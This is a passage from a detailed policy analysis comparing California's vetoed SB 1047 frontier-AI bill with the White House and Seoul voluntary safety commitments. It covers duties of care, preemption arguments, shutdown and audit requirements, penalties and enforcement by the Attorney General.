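Now suppose that the company owes a duty of reasonable care, and the Attorney General claims that it fell short. The June version of the bill included factors for a court to weigh, and the enrolled bill kept the comparison with other developers as relevant but not conclusive. A court might ask:

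- **Was the plan good enough?** The June version required a protocol, written before training, that identified specific tests sufficient to give reasonable assurance. A plan that mentioned only "expert review" would look thin.
- **What did comparable companies do?** Altman told the US Senate that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4 before its release. The Attorney General would put that figure next to two weeks, although not all of the six months went on biology.
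- **Did anyone test modified copies?** The trade associations' own example was a third party who fine-tunes a model on weapons data that the original developer never used. The bill covered many such copies, so a careful developer might have had to try this first.
- **Did the model add anything to public knowledge?** The bill excluded harm from information that people could reasonably find elsewhere. Six biologists with the model cannot settle this on their own. The company would want a second group working with only a search engine, for comparison.
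- **Did the company follow its own protocol and record what it found?** Skipping a planned test would count against it, even if the pledge never required that test.

The duty would therefore have changed the experiment. A lawyer who read these questions in advance would tell the company to test for longer, include fine-tuned copies and add a comparison group. The pledge allows all of these steps but doesn't recommend any of them.

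The outcome also matters. If nothing goes wrong, the Attorney General may never look at the two weeks of testing. But suppose a year later a group obtains a copy of the model, removes the filter, trains the model further on pathogen data and uses it to prepare an attack. The company had treated the two wrong answers as reassuring, but an expert witness now testifies that a little extra training was an obvious way to correct them.

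The legal question would still be what a careful developer should have done before the release. But judges and jurors would know about the attack when they heard the evidence, and the two sides would dispute what had been obvious beforehand. None of this would affect whether the company had kept its pledge.

The answer to the trade associations' question is that releasing the model with some risk remaining could have been reasonable. A company that had tested as thoroughly as its peers and written down why it judged the remaining risk acceptable would have had a good defence. But nobody could have told the company in advance whether two weeks and a filter were enough.

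Supporters can fairly say that a company that meant its promise would have wanted to do the more careful tests anyway. That is a reason to think the bill was a good idea, but supporters who argue this also accept that the bill could require more testing than the company had promised.

### A promise made to Washington

OpenAI (2024) made a different objection in its 21 August letter to Wiener. Jason Kwon, who signed it, argued for federal rules largely on national security grounds. He wrote that federal agencies hold the expertise on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that states competing for the few specialists would spread them too thinly. He was content for states to deal with deepfakes or bias in hiring.

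Kwon listed the White House commitments among the federal government's efforts on AI safety, alongside international agreements that the Biden administration had joined, such as the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Declaration. This implies that OpenAI had made its promises as part of a federal policy, and that a state should not take them over. The California Chamber of Commerce made nearly the same argument in its floor alert. It wrote that its members wanted a national approach, "which is why many of our members have signed on" to the White House commitments.

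Kwon's letter describes those commitments in two incompatible ways. Kwon first writes that the White House secured them and "subsequently" issued the executive order on AI, but later writes that OpenAI "signed on to" an order "that included a series of voluntary commitments". The first account is right, since the order came three months after the commitments.

The confusion mattered more after President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. If the commitments had been part of the order, they would have ended less than five months after Kwon offered them as evidence of federal progress. They were separate promises, so the revocation did not cancel them, but it removed much of the federal policy around them.

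Andreessen Horowitz argued that a court would strike down SB 1047 under the "dormant Commerce Clause", a constitutional doctrine that limits how far a state may burden trade with other states. If the firm was right, California could not have enforced the bill's duties even if every company had promised to perform them. No court had to decide the question because the governor vetoed the bill.

Wiener had already replied to the general argument for federal rules. He wrote to Lofgren that, apart from its law on TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks". California had repeatedly stepped in, with laws on data privacy, social media and net neutrality. The California Chamber of Commerce insisted that the federal government "IS acting" and pointed to the draft guidance NIST had just published under the executive order.

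But guidance does not bind companies. Kwon also named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. He said one backed the federal AI Safety Institute, one widened access to research resources, and one strengthened the AI workforce through education. He did not say that any of them would require a company to test a model. To govern companies' conduct, the federal approach he wanted California to respect relied mostly on promises.

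The trade associations soon weakened the objection themselves. In a 6 September letter asking Newsom for a veto, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) praised the White House commitments and said the coalition would "even support doing something similar in California", through an executive order or a bill the following year. The coalition therefore did not think such commitments should be left only to the federal government. OpenAI took a firmer line, so the concession cannot be attributed to it.

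In the same letter, the coalition asked Newsom not to let the "unknown outcomes of upcoming elections" push California into hasty policy, noting correctly that the state could always act later. But it had also recommended building on the safety standards produced under Biden's order, and that order turned out to depend on the election.

The Seoul commitments are also awkward for OpenAI's argument, because a government other than Washington announced them. Kwon's letter mentions the Seoul Declaration, a statement by governments, but not the commitments OpenAI had made at the same summit, three months before the letter. These 2024 commitments are much harder to present as an American federal arrangement than the 2023 pledges.

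A preference for one national rule is reasonable. Fifty states could each define a safety incident differently, and a company could spend money complying with each definition without making anyone safer. But this objection to a state law is about who should create the duties, and it gives no reason to think that the duties in SB 1047 differed from what the companies had promised.

### What companies would promise next

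Turning promises into law may also affect the promises that companies make afterwards. If a specific public promise may become a legal duty, a cautious company will make fewer promises or word them more loosely. This argument is a reconstruction, since the opponents' main letters do not make it.

SB 1047 might have encouraged this in a second way, because one factor in the June text was whether a developer had followed its own protocol. Suppose one company writes that 20 biologists will test each model for three months, and another promises "appropriate expert evaluation". If both use 15 biologists for ten weeks, only the first has clearly broken its own rules. A lawyer reviewing the protocols before publication would notice this difference.

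Andreessen Horowitz came closest to this argument when it complained about paperwork. The version of the bill it criticised required companies to certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury. The firm predicted that startups would hire lawyers, who would tell them to list every imaginable risk, "diluting their informational value". It cited a 2021 study by Joost Impink and colleagues, who found that beyond a certain level, additional financial disclosures were associated with worse decisions by analysts.

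The firm predicted that documents would include too much, whereas the argument here is that companies would promise too little. Both assume that companies have an incentive to write for a future court case instead of for the reader. Later amendments somewhat weakened the firm's prediction before the final vote by removing the threat of perjury.

Supporters had no occasion to answer this argument because no prominent opponent pressed it, but the bill's text suggests a reply. A company can make a voluntary framework as vague as it likes, whereas the June text required the protocol to identify specific tests and listed the protocol's "rigor and detail" among the factors for judging a developer. A company that wrote "appropriate expert evaluation" would have avoided breaking its own rules but would have been more likely to fall short when compared with other companies.

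This protection works only if some companies keep their protocols specific. If every developer's lawyers gave the same advice, all the protocols would become vaguer, and each would still look comparable to the rest. The enrolled bill did not make that comparison conclusive, so a court could have looked beyond it, but the court would have needed another standard of good practice.

Some early evidence also suggests that companies keep making promises when a law is in prospect. OpenAI, Google and Meta all signed the Seoul commitments, which were more demanding than the White House ones. SB 1047 was already before the Legislature, and the companies could see that a California senator was trying to turn their earlier promises into law.

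This evidence is limited because the bill had not yet passed the Assembly or reached the Governor, and a company might treat a possible law very differently from one in force. The effect on future promises was therefore a real but unproven risk in 2024, and only companies' conduct under later laws could test it.

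## What the bill took from the pledges, added and left out

The table below compares the enrolled bill with the eight White House commitments and the eight numbered paragraphs of the Seoul commitments. Each verdict is relative to whichever pledge went further. "Same" means that the core duty matches, even if the wording differs. "New" means that neither pledge contained the duty, and "absent" means that the bill has no counterpart to the promise. "Opening" refers to the unnumbered text at the start of the Seoul commitments, where the signatories reaffirmed the White House list.

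| Duty | White House item | Seoul paragraph | Enrolled bill | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for weapons, cyber and autonomy risks | 1 | I | 22603(a)(3)(C), (b)(1) | Same |
| Use outside experts in testing | 1 | Opening, I | None | Absent |
| Protect model weights | 3 | III | 22603(a)(1) | Same |
| Publish a safety plan | 1, in part | Opening, VII | 22603(a)(3), (a)(7) | Stricter |
| Make particular people responsible | None | VI | 22603(a)(4) | Same |
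| Set and explain risk limits in advance | None | II | 22603(a)(3)(H), for shutdown only | Looser |
| Withhold a model whose risk stays too high | None | IV | 22603(c) | Stricter |
| Stop developing such a model | None | IV | 22603(a)(3)(A), (a)(8), in part | Looser |
| Share information about dangers | 2 | Opening | 22603(g), incidents within 72 hours | Stricter |
| Be able to shut the model down | None | None | 22603(a)(2) | Stricter (new) |
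| Hire an outside auditor every year | None | VIII, disclosure only | 22603(e) | Stricter (new) |
| File a signed compliance statement | None | None | 22603(f), (h) | Stricter (new) |
| Protect whistleblowers | None | None | 22607 | Stricter (new) |
| Check customers of large computing clusters | None | None | 22604 | Stricter (new) |
| Answer for modified copies | None | I, foreseeable misuse | 22602(f), 22603 | Stricter |
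| Publish each model's test results | 6 | Opening | 22603(b)(2), record and keep only | Looser |
| Watermark AI-generated content | 5 | Opening | None | Absent |
| Reward outsiders who find flaws | 4 | Opening | None | Absent |
| Research bias and other societal risks | 7 | Opening | None | Absent |
| Build AI for society's greatest challenges | 8 | Opening | None | Absent |

Counting the verdicts would be misleading because some duties are much more burdensome than others. An annual audit, for example, costs a company far more than naming a responsible manager.

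### Testing, security and planning

The pledges and the bill overlap most in what a company had to test for. Section 22603(b)(1) would have required a developer to assess whether its model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm.

Testing for the dangers on the White House list would have covered most of the harms in the bill, although the list omits nuclear weapons. Even the list's item on self-replication has a rough counterpart in the bill, which required developers' tests to address whether a model could be used to create another dangerous one.

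The White House signatories promised to use independent experts in testing their models, but the bill did not require any outside testing. The auditor it required would have checked only whether the developer had complied with the law. A company that tested its models using only its own staff could have obeyed the bill while breaking its White House promise.

The White House pledges and SB 1047 both cover the theft of model weights but set different standards for protecting them. The companies that signed the pledges promised safeguards consistent with those for their "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets", so a company that protected all its secrets poorly could have kept its promise while protecting its weights just as poorly.

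The bill as passed tied security protections to the model's risks, including those from "advanced persistent threats". These are skilled, well-funded attackers who try to stay inside a network for a long time. The White House text is more specific about methods, including a programme to detect insider threats. A company that followed either text well would probably have come close to following the other.

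The Seoul safety framework and the bill's safety and security protocol are nearly the same kind of document. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares nine sets of rules for frontier AI, including SB 1047 and the Seoul commitments. It found four duties in all nine: adopting a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and reducing them. This is good independent evidence for Wiener's claim, although such a general comparison leaves out most of the legal detail that would matter to a company.

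The bill required a protocol specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. The nearest equivalent in AGORA's copy of the Seoul text is a sentence saying it should be possible to assess whether a company's thresholds have been breached. The bill also required the protocol before training began, while the Seoul signatories had until early 2025 to publish a framework, regardless of what they trained before then.

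The Seoul pledge is slightly more demanding than the bill in two places. Signatories agreed to give public reasons when they changed their approach, whereas the bill would have required a developer to publish the changed protocol within 30 days but not to explain the change. Signatories also agreed to weigh the benefit to society before withholding sensitive commercial information. The bill would have let a developer redact whatever was reasonably necessary to protect a trade secret without weighing that benefit, although the Attorney General could have asked for the full version.

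The bill matched the pledges more closely on responsibility inside the company. The Seoul signatories promised to assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" to safety. The bill required a developer to designate senior personnel to make sure employees and contractors followed the protocol as written, but it did not mention resources.

### When a model is too dangerous to release

The White House commitments contain no promise to hold back a dangerous model. A signatory could test a model, publish alarming results and release it anyway without breaking the commitments. The bill's central prohibition, in section 22603(c), therefore has a counterpart only in the Seoul commitments.

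This makes no difference for OpenAI, Google, Meta or Anthropic, which had signed both the White House and Seoul commitments. But seven other White House signatories had not signed the Seoul commitments when the Legislature voted: Adobe, Apple, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Nvidia signed them in February 2025, along with Magic AI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai (MLex, 2025).

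The Seoul promise to withhold a model depends on risk thresholds that each company sets for itself. The company has to explain how it chose them and give examples of situations that would cross them. It should also take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate".

Section 22603(c) would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The bill defined the harms, and a court would have decided whether a risk was unreasonable, so neither choice was left to the company.

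The two tests can give different results. In a simplified example, a company decides to accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that its model enables a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage. It estimates the chance at 1 in 2,000 and releases the model, keeping its Seoul promise. The expected damage is $500 million divided by 2,000, or $250,000 a year.

Now suppose a monitoring system costing $50,000 a year would have halved the risk. It would have prevented $125,000 of expected damage a year, more than twice its cost. The Attorney General could have argued that the remaining risk was unreasonable because the company could have reduced it so cheaply. That argument would have been much weaker if the system had cost $5 million a year.

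*Guide to SB 1047*, a detailed reading of the near-final bill by the blogger thezvi, who supported it, makes the same general point that reasonable care involves balancing costs against benefits. A company's own threshold need not involve that balancing. Real risk estimates are also far less precise than these figures, so a court would have had to judge the company's reasoning more than its arithmetic.

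A pledge could sometimes have been stricter than the bill. A company might promise never to release a model that gives a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, however unlikely anyone is to use that help. A court might find the same release reasonable, given the model's benefits and safeguards. But it is fairer to call the bill stricter overall, because a company can raise its own threshold if it publishes its reasons, and it could not have changed the statutory standard.

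The prohibition on release in section 22603(c) depends on the risk that the model poses. It does not mention reasonable care, although the bill's duty to put safeguards in place before release does. On a literal reading, a developer that tested carefully but missed a danger could have broken the rule by releasing the model. A court would probably have asked what the developer could have known at the time, but the text does not require this.

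In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to vetted organisations because it could find security holes in software. CSIS considered this consistent with the Seoul commitments, but pointed out that no authority could have required the restriction and that another company might have decided differently.

### The promise not to develop

The Seoul commitments went further than the bill in restricting development. In the extreme case, signatories promised not to "develop or deploy" a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. Section 22603(c) of the bill covered only use and release, and it exempted use for training, reasonable evaluation and compliance with the law. If a company found halfway through training that its model could help design a pathogen, it could have finished training the model and kept it for study without violating that section.

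Other clauses narrow the gap. In its safety and security protocol, the developer had to set out protections that would satisfy its duty to take reasonable care to avoid "producing" a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A separate clause required reasonable care to prevent models from posing such risks. The developer also had to describe when it would order a full shutdown, which included stopping any training in progress.

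A company that kept training its pathogen-designing model might therefore have breached its duty of care, especially if it had no plan for making the model safe. But unlike the Seoul promise, the bill did not expressly require the company to stop. This matters because an unreleased model can still cause harm, for example if someone steals its weights. The bill relied on the developer's security to prevent such theft.

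### Duties that went beyond the pledges

Before training a model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a full shutdown, which meant stopping the training and shutting down every copy of the model and its derivatives that the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, for example if a power company relied on the model.

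Opponents feared that the bill's shutdown requirement would prevent developers from releasing models whose weights anyone can download. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the June amendments let developers build the shutdown capability into their hardware instead of the model, and excluded derivatives outside the developers' control. A company that had published a model's weights would have had to switch off only its own copies.

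From 1 January 2026, SB 1047 would have required a developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor's report would have had to identify any violations and assess the developer's internal controls, and the developer would have had to publish a redacted copy. Companies that signed the Seoul pledges committed only to explaining how, if at all, outsiders help check their conduct.

The June version of the bill would have barred developers from releasing a model without an auditor's certificate. The enrolled bill dropped that requirement. A bad report from the auditor would have been public and available to the Attorney General, but it would not automatically have blocked a release.

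SB 1047 would have required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a statement of compliance every year while the model remained in commercial or public use. The statement had to describe how the officer had checked compliance. It also had to assess the risk that the safety protocol might fail to prevent a critical harm even if everyone followed it. The first statement would have been due within 30 days of the model's release or its first use for ordinary work.

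**Incident reports.** Developers would have had 72 hours to report any event that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. These events included stolen or escaped weights, a critical failure of safety controls, unauthorised use of a model to cause critical harm, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. The 72 hours would have begun once the developer knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred, so it could not have waited for a full investigation. Thezvi noted that 72 hours was already standard for reporting cybersecurity incidents.

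**Whistleblower protection.** The bill would have barred developers from retaliating against employees who reported dangers to the Attorney General or the state Labor Commissioner. The protection would have extended to contractors, and to unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. It would have covered reports about models too small for the bill's other duties, and about serious dangers even where the employer had broken no law. Developers would also have had to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to whoever reported a problem. The Seoul commitments were one of only two sets of rules in CSIS's comparison that did not mention whistleblower protection.

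**Customer checks.** Section 22604 applied to companies that operate large computing clusters, whether or not they build AI models. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to:

- record the customer's identity, business purpose and method of payment;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- keep the internet addresses the customer used, with dates and times;
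- keep records of its checks for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request;
- be able to shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

A cluster qualified if it could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second and had fast enough internal connections. At that speed, it would reach the bill's size threshold for covered models, 10^26 operations, in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Real training runs take longer because clusters run below their theoretical maximum. Some operators, such as Amazon and Microsoft, had signed both pledges, but neither pledge commits them to investigating customers.

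Many of a developer's duties under SB 1047 also applied to "covered model derivatives", meaning copies of its model and certain modified versions. The Seoul signatories promised to consider "foreseeable use and misuse", which could include modification by someone else, but neither pledge makes the original developer responsible for a modified copy.

The Assembly committee doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of such copies. It cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. Yet under the June version, the original developer stayed responsible until someone else had fine-tuned the model with nearly a third of the minimum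 computing power for a covered model.

The enrolled bill left this unclear. It defined a fine-tuned derivative as a copy modified with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost *above* $10 million. Read literally, that definition leaves out the cheap modifications that worried the committee.

Thezvi read the bill the other way, as making the original developer responsible for any fine-tune that cost less than $10 million, and the drafters probably meant this. Under either reading, the developer would have had to explain in its protocol how its tests dealt with later modifications, regardless of what the modifications cost.

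### Promises the bill left alone

Four White House commitments have no real counterpart in the bill: watermarks, rewards for people who report flaws, research on societal risks, and the use of AI against problems such as cancer and climate change. Most of these omissions are unsurprising because the bill was about catastrophes. The omission of rewards is more surprising, because an outsider who finds a way around a model's safeguards could help prevent a critical harm by reporting it.

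The bill included a duty loosely related to watermarking. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to ensure that people could trace a model's actions, and any critical harm they caused, back to that model. Watermarks identify pictures, video and sound, while this duty would have applied to something like a cyberattack, where investigators need to know which model carried it out. Neither pledge covers that kind of tracing.

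The most important omission concerns test results, which the White House signatories had promised to publish for each significant new model. The bill required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them, and to keep the records for as long as the model was available plus five years. The enrolled bill did not require developers to publish the results, although Thezvi wrote that they would have to.

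The Attorney General would have learned the outcome of the developer's risk assessment from the compliance statement. The bill exempted protocols and audit reports from California's public records law but not these statements, so a journalist might have been able to request one unless another exemption applied. That is still much less disclosure than companies had pledged, which was to publish their results when they released a model.

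### Which companies and models each text covered

The pledges cover only the organisations that signed them. However, they could apply to models that the bill did not cover, because they mostly depend on what a model can do rather than on the size and cost of its training.

The pledges also differ in which models they cover. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), in the version for companies that joined in September, applies to models more powerful than the signing company's own best, while the July version applies to models more powerful than the industry's best. The September version would have covered a Cohere model that beat the company's previous one but was weaker than GPT-4, whereas the July version would not have covered the same release by Inflection, which signed in July. The Seoul text covers highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced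 ones.

The bill would have covered no model on the market when the Assembly committee examined it. The committee estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the computing power needed to qualify. CSIS reported that by May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking only three models above 10^26 operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. These counts rely on outside estimates and may miss some models, but they suggest that many models near the frontier would have fallen outside the bill.

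Only the Legislature, not the state agency in charge of the computing threshold, could have changed the $100 million cost threshold. Thezvi expected the price of 10^26 operations to fall below $100 million by 2027. In that case, the cost threshold would have determined which models the bill covered.

Some capable models would have fallen outside both the pledges and the bill. The Chinese company DeepSeek had signed neither pledge. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, reportedly cost only $6 million, although CSIS noted that the work behind it seemed to have cost much more in total. If the reported figure is roughly right, R1 fell far below the bill's threshold.

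The bill went further than the White House commitments on models that companies use internally. The White House promises on testing and reporting apply to major public releases. The bill would have required developers to complete their assessment before using a covered model for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance.

Suppose a company's engineers use a new model to write software for six months before customers can buy it. The White House commitments would require tests by the public release. The bill would have required an assessment before the engineers started, and section 22603(c) would have prohibited their work if the risk was unreasonable. The Seoul commitments are closer to the bill because they cover risks across a model's whole life, but they let the company decide when to assess those risks during training.

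### A company that kept every promise

A hypothetical company has signed both pledges and kept them completely. It has published a safety framework with clear thresholds, and outside experts have helped test its models for biological and cyber risks. It guards its weights well, pays people who report flaws, watermarks its images and publishes its test results. It now plans to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations at a cost of $150 million, so SB 1047 would have covered the model.

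The company would have had a good start on the bill's main duties. To comply fully, it would still have had to do the following:

- **Before training:** expand its framework into a protocol that met the bill's requirements, including how it tests for later modifications and when it would order a shutdown. It would also have needed the ability to carry out that shutdown.
- **Before using the model for ordinary work:** finish its assessment of critical harms, record the tests so that others could repeat them, and take reasonable care to make the model's actions traceable.
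- **Within 30 days of that first use:** send the Attorney General a statement signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior.
- **Every year:** hire an auditor and publish a redacted report, review its protocol and submit a new statement.
- **After a safety incident:** report it within 72 hours.
- **For its staff:** explain their rights as whistleblowers and run an anonymous reporting channel, keeping the records for seven years.
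- **If it rented out a large computing cluster:** check its biggest customers and be able to shut down their work.

Several of these tasks would have been cheap for a company spending $150 million on training. Thezvi thought the yearly statement would be easy to produce from work the company was already doing. He called the audit the first requirement that someone might reasonably say imposed real and otherwise unnecessary costs. He presumed a company of this size could easily afford one, but said this was outside his expertise.

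Experts told CSIS researchers that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have considered SB 1047 too burdensome at the time. The European Union's legislators never considered mandatory shutdowns or duties for computing providers when negotiating their own AI law. This suggests that people familiar with regulating AI saw these duties as a substantial addition to the pledges, though it doesn't show that the duties were expensive.

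Under the enrolled bill, a company whose tests found no danger would still have had to undergo the audit, submit the signed statements and maintain the shutdown capability. An earlier version had a "limited duty exemption", which let a developer avoid most of the requirements by certifying that a model had no hazardous capabilities. The Assembly committee removed it, partly because developers had to make that judgement before training, when there was no model to test.

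## What the Attorney General could do, and Anthropic's objection to acting before harm

The pledges already had some legal force before SB 1047, because a company that misleads the public about its own conduct can break consumer protection law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the Federal Trade Commission has long used it against companies that broke their own privacy policies. It could do so even if no law required the companies to make those promises.

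California's unfair competition law similarly covers fraudulent business practices. According to the text on LegiPlex, a legislation database, public lawyers such as the Attorney General and district attorneys can seek up to $2,500 for each violation. Private individuals can sue if they have lost money or property as a result. The total depends heavily on how a court counts violations. One misleading web page might cost a company $2,500 as a single violation, but up to $250 million if the court counted a violation for each of 100,000 subscribers who read it.

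To use either law against a safety pledge, a lawyer would need a statement specific enough to be false and likely to mislead ordinary customers about something they cared about. Suppose a company states on its website that outside biologists tested its latest model, when none did. That is a false statement of fact, and some customers may have chosen the product because of it.

A promise to "work toward" sharing information is much harder to sue over, because the company can say it is still trying. A company that sincerely planned a test and later dropped it may not have deceived anyone when it made the promise. A company could also argue that it made the White House commitments to the government and that no customer relied on them, though this argument would be weaker if it had advertised them.

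Both laws also allow the company to promise nothing. They are about deception, so a company that accurately reported very poor tests would not have deceived anyone.

Anthropic (2024) told Newsom in a letter of 21 August that "nothing prevents companies from making misleading statements" about their safety protocols or test results. That was too strong, given these two laws. The bigger practical obstacle is one Anthropic also raised, that the public and lawmakers had no way to verify whether companies followed their plans. An outsider can rarely prove that a test inside a company never happened. Neither Anthropic's letters nor Wiener's letter of 1 July mentions a case of anyone using consumer protection law against an AI safety pledge.

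SB 1047 relied partly on existing law. Section 22607 would have prohibited false or materially misleading statements about a protocol, but only where they violated the part of California's code that contains the unfair competition law, or some other state law. The bill would therefore have added to the law on honesty mainly by giving the Attorney General more evidence of whether a company was telling the truth, through audits, signed statements, protected whistleblowers and access to the unredacted protocol.

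### Who could sue, and for how much

Under section 22606 of the enrolled bill, only the Attorney General could have sued a developer for breaking its safety duties, so a customer or competitor could not have used the bill to sue over a protocol that looked weak. An employee who suffered retaliation could have asked a court for a temporary order, and people injured by a model would have kept their ordinary right to sue, since the section did not limit other laws.

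The Attorney General could have sought a civil penalty, a payment to the state as punishment, only for violations that caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or that constituted "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". These penalties would have begun on 1 January 2026.

The harm did not have to be a critical harm. Suppose a developer neglects its security, and an intruder takes the model and uses it to steal $2 million from a bank. That theft would count even though the loss is far below the bill's $500 million threshold. The developer could have faced a penalty if the Attorney General showed that the poor security violated the bill and caused the loss.

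The clause about public safety is also ambiguous. If "imminent" describes only "risk", any threat to public safety, however distant, would have been enough. A court would probably have read "imminent" as describing both the risk and the threat, because otherwise almost any breach of a safety rule might have qualified.

The bill tied the maximum penalty to the cost of training. In April 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce objected to a cap of 10 percent of a model's cost, excluding labour (CalChamber, 2024). The enrolled bill counted only the computing power used for training, valued at average market prices for cloud computing. A company that trained cheaply on its own chips would therefore have faced the same cap as one that rented the same amount of computing power at the average price.

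| Market cost of training compute | Maximum for a first violation (10 percent) | Maximum for a later violation (30 percent) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| $500 million | $50 million | $150 million |

A newly trained model had to cost more than $100 million to be covered, so the top row is roughly the lowest cap for such a model. It is unclear from the text whether a "subsequent" violation meant one after an earlier judgment or the next one in the same lawsuit. If it meant the latter, three violations involving the $500 million model could have brought penalties of $50 million, $150 million and $150 million, or $350 million in total.

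Penalties for auditors and operators of large computing clusters had much lower limits, starting at $50,000 and reaching $10 million for a group of related violations. Developers had no such overall limit. The harm condition that protected developers from penalties over their safety duties did not cover auditors or cluster operators, so the state could have penalised them without showing that anyone had suffered harm.

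The bill put no cap on damages. After a disaster causing $500 million of damage, full compensation would have been 50 times the maximum first penalty for a $100 million model. The Attorney General could also have sought legal costs and punitive damages, the latter of which California law reserves for cases of oppression, fraud or malice. The penalties would have gone into a state law enforcement fund, but the enrolled text does not specify who would have received the damages. The June version described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mentioned "persons aggrieved".

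The bill would also have blocked two ways of avoiding payment. A developer could not have used its terms of service to pass liability on to customers in exchange for access to its products. It also could not have avoided paying by using a subsidiary with no money, if it had set up the subsidiary to limit its liability unreasonably and this would have prevented the state from collecting.

### Court orders before any harm

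Section 22606 did not require harm for injunctive relief (a court order to do something or stop doing it) or declaratory relief (a ruling on what the law requires or whether someone has broken it). The Attorney General could therefore have sued over a harmless violation, even though it carried no civil penalty.

An order could have cost a company more than a penalty. If a court delayed a product by three months, and that product would have earned $100 million a month, the company would have lost $300 million in sales. The maximum penalty for a first violation involving a $500 million model was $50 million. But a judge would not have had to grant such an order, and a delay that long would have been hard to justify for a paperwork failure.

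According to the Assembly committee's summary, the June version allowed the Attorney General to seek injunctions, damages or a full shutdown only in response to harm or an imminent threat. The summary listed civil penalties separately, without clearly applying the same condition to them. The enrolled bill required harm or a threat for civil penalties against developers but not for injunctions. If the summary is accurate, the final bill made penalties harder to seek than the June version did, and injunctions easier.

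The June version also explicitly allowed a court to order the deletion of a model and its weights. The enrolled bill does not mention deletion, but its list of remedies ends with "any other relief that the court deems appropriate", so a developer would still have had some reason to worry about losing a $500 million model.

Wiener (2024) described much narrower powers in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He wrote on 1 July that the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer failed to evaluate its model or reduce catastrophic risk "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The draft of the bill then in print dated from 20 June, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*.

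The Assembly committee had examined the text, including its proposed amendments, two days earlier. According to its summary, an imminent threat could justify legal action before anyone was harmed, and the harm did not have to be catastrophic. The summary is not the exact wording of the 20 June bill, but Wiener's statement could be right only if the summary were badly wrong. Anthropic, which read a slightly later version, also thought the state could sue for large penalties "even if no actual harm has occurred".

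Wiener was answering the claim that the bill created a new liability risk for startups. He was right that a lawsuit for catastrophic damages would have required a catastrophe, but his "if and only if" covered every lawsuit under the bill. That broader claim was wrong in July and was still wrong about the enrolled bill.

### Does comparison with competitors raise standards?

Several of the bill's duties required reasonable care. Section 22606 listed four things for a court to consider when deciding whether a developer had taken it:

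- the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully the developer had implemented and followed it;
- whether the protocol, in quality and implementation, was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models;
- how well the developer had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risk of critical harm.

A similar list in the June version had less authority. A new state body was to use it when proposing jury instructions, which the state's Judicial Council could have declined to adopt. That list included whether following the protocol might plausibly have prevented the harm. Under the enrolled bill, the only question about the protocol was how far the developer had followed it, so skipping a test would have counted against a developer even if the test would probably have found nothing.

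This part of the bill came closest to making a promise binding by having the court check whether a company had followed the rules it chose for its own protocol. The comparison with competitors went further, because a company that kept all its promises could still have fallen short if the others had promised more.

The argument for comparing developers is that it would have put pressure on the least careful company. Under the pledges, a developer can publish a weak framework and follow it fully, but the bill would have let the Attorney General compare that framework with a competitor's and ask why the competitor did more. Since developers would have had to publish their protocols, each could also have learned what the others were doing.

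But the comparison might also have given the most careful company a reason to do less. Suppose five developers of similar models test for dangerous capabilities for 12, 10, 8, 8 and 2 weeks. The two-week developer looks worse than the others, so its lawyers advise it to test for eight. The 12-week developer could cut its testing to eight weeks and still look comparable. If all five settle on eight weeks, the least careful developer has quadrupled its testing and the most careful has cut back by a third, but the average is still eight weeks.

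Other parts of the bill made such a cut harder. The developer would have had to change its protocol first and publish the new version, and a court would also have considered the quality of the protocol itself. American negligence law also doesn't treat common practice as proof of care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, even though most tugs had none. The bill's phrase "relevant but not conclusive" would have allowed a court to reason the same way.

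The small number of developers would have made the comparison less reliable. So few models exceeded the bill's initial computing threshold that a developer might have had only one or two competitors to be compared with, and the first developer to build a model with a new dangerous ability would have had none.

The comparison would probably have raised the lowest standards, since a developer that had fallen far behind would have had a clear reason to catch up. A leader that cut back would have lost a useful defence in case of disaster. But leaders would have had little reason to move much further ahead, because the bill did not distinguish between a slightly superior protocol and a far superior one.

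### Anthropic's proposal to rely on liability

Anthropic (2024) proposed the most detailed alternative to the bill's enforcement system in a 23 July letter to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The company, which develops the Claude models, already had a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. It did not support the bill as written but promised to support it if legislators made all the changes it requested.

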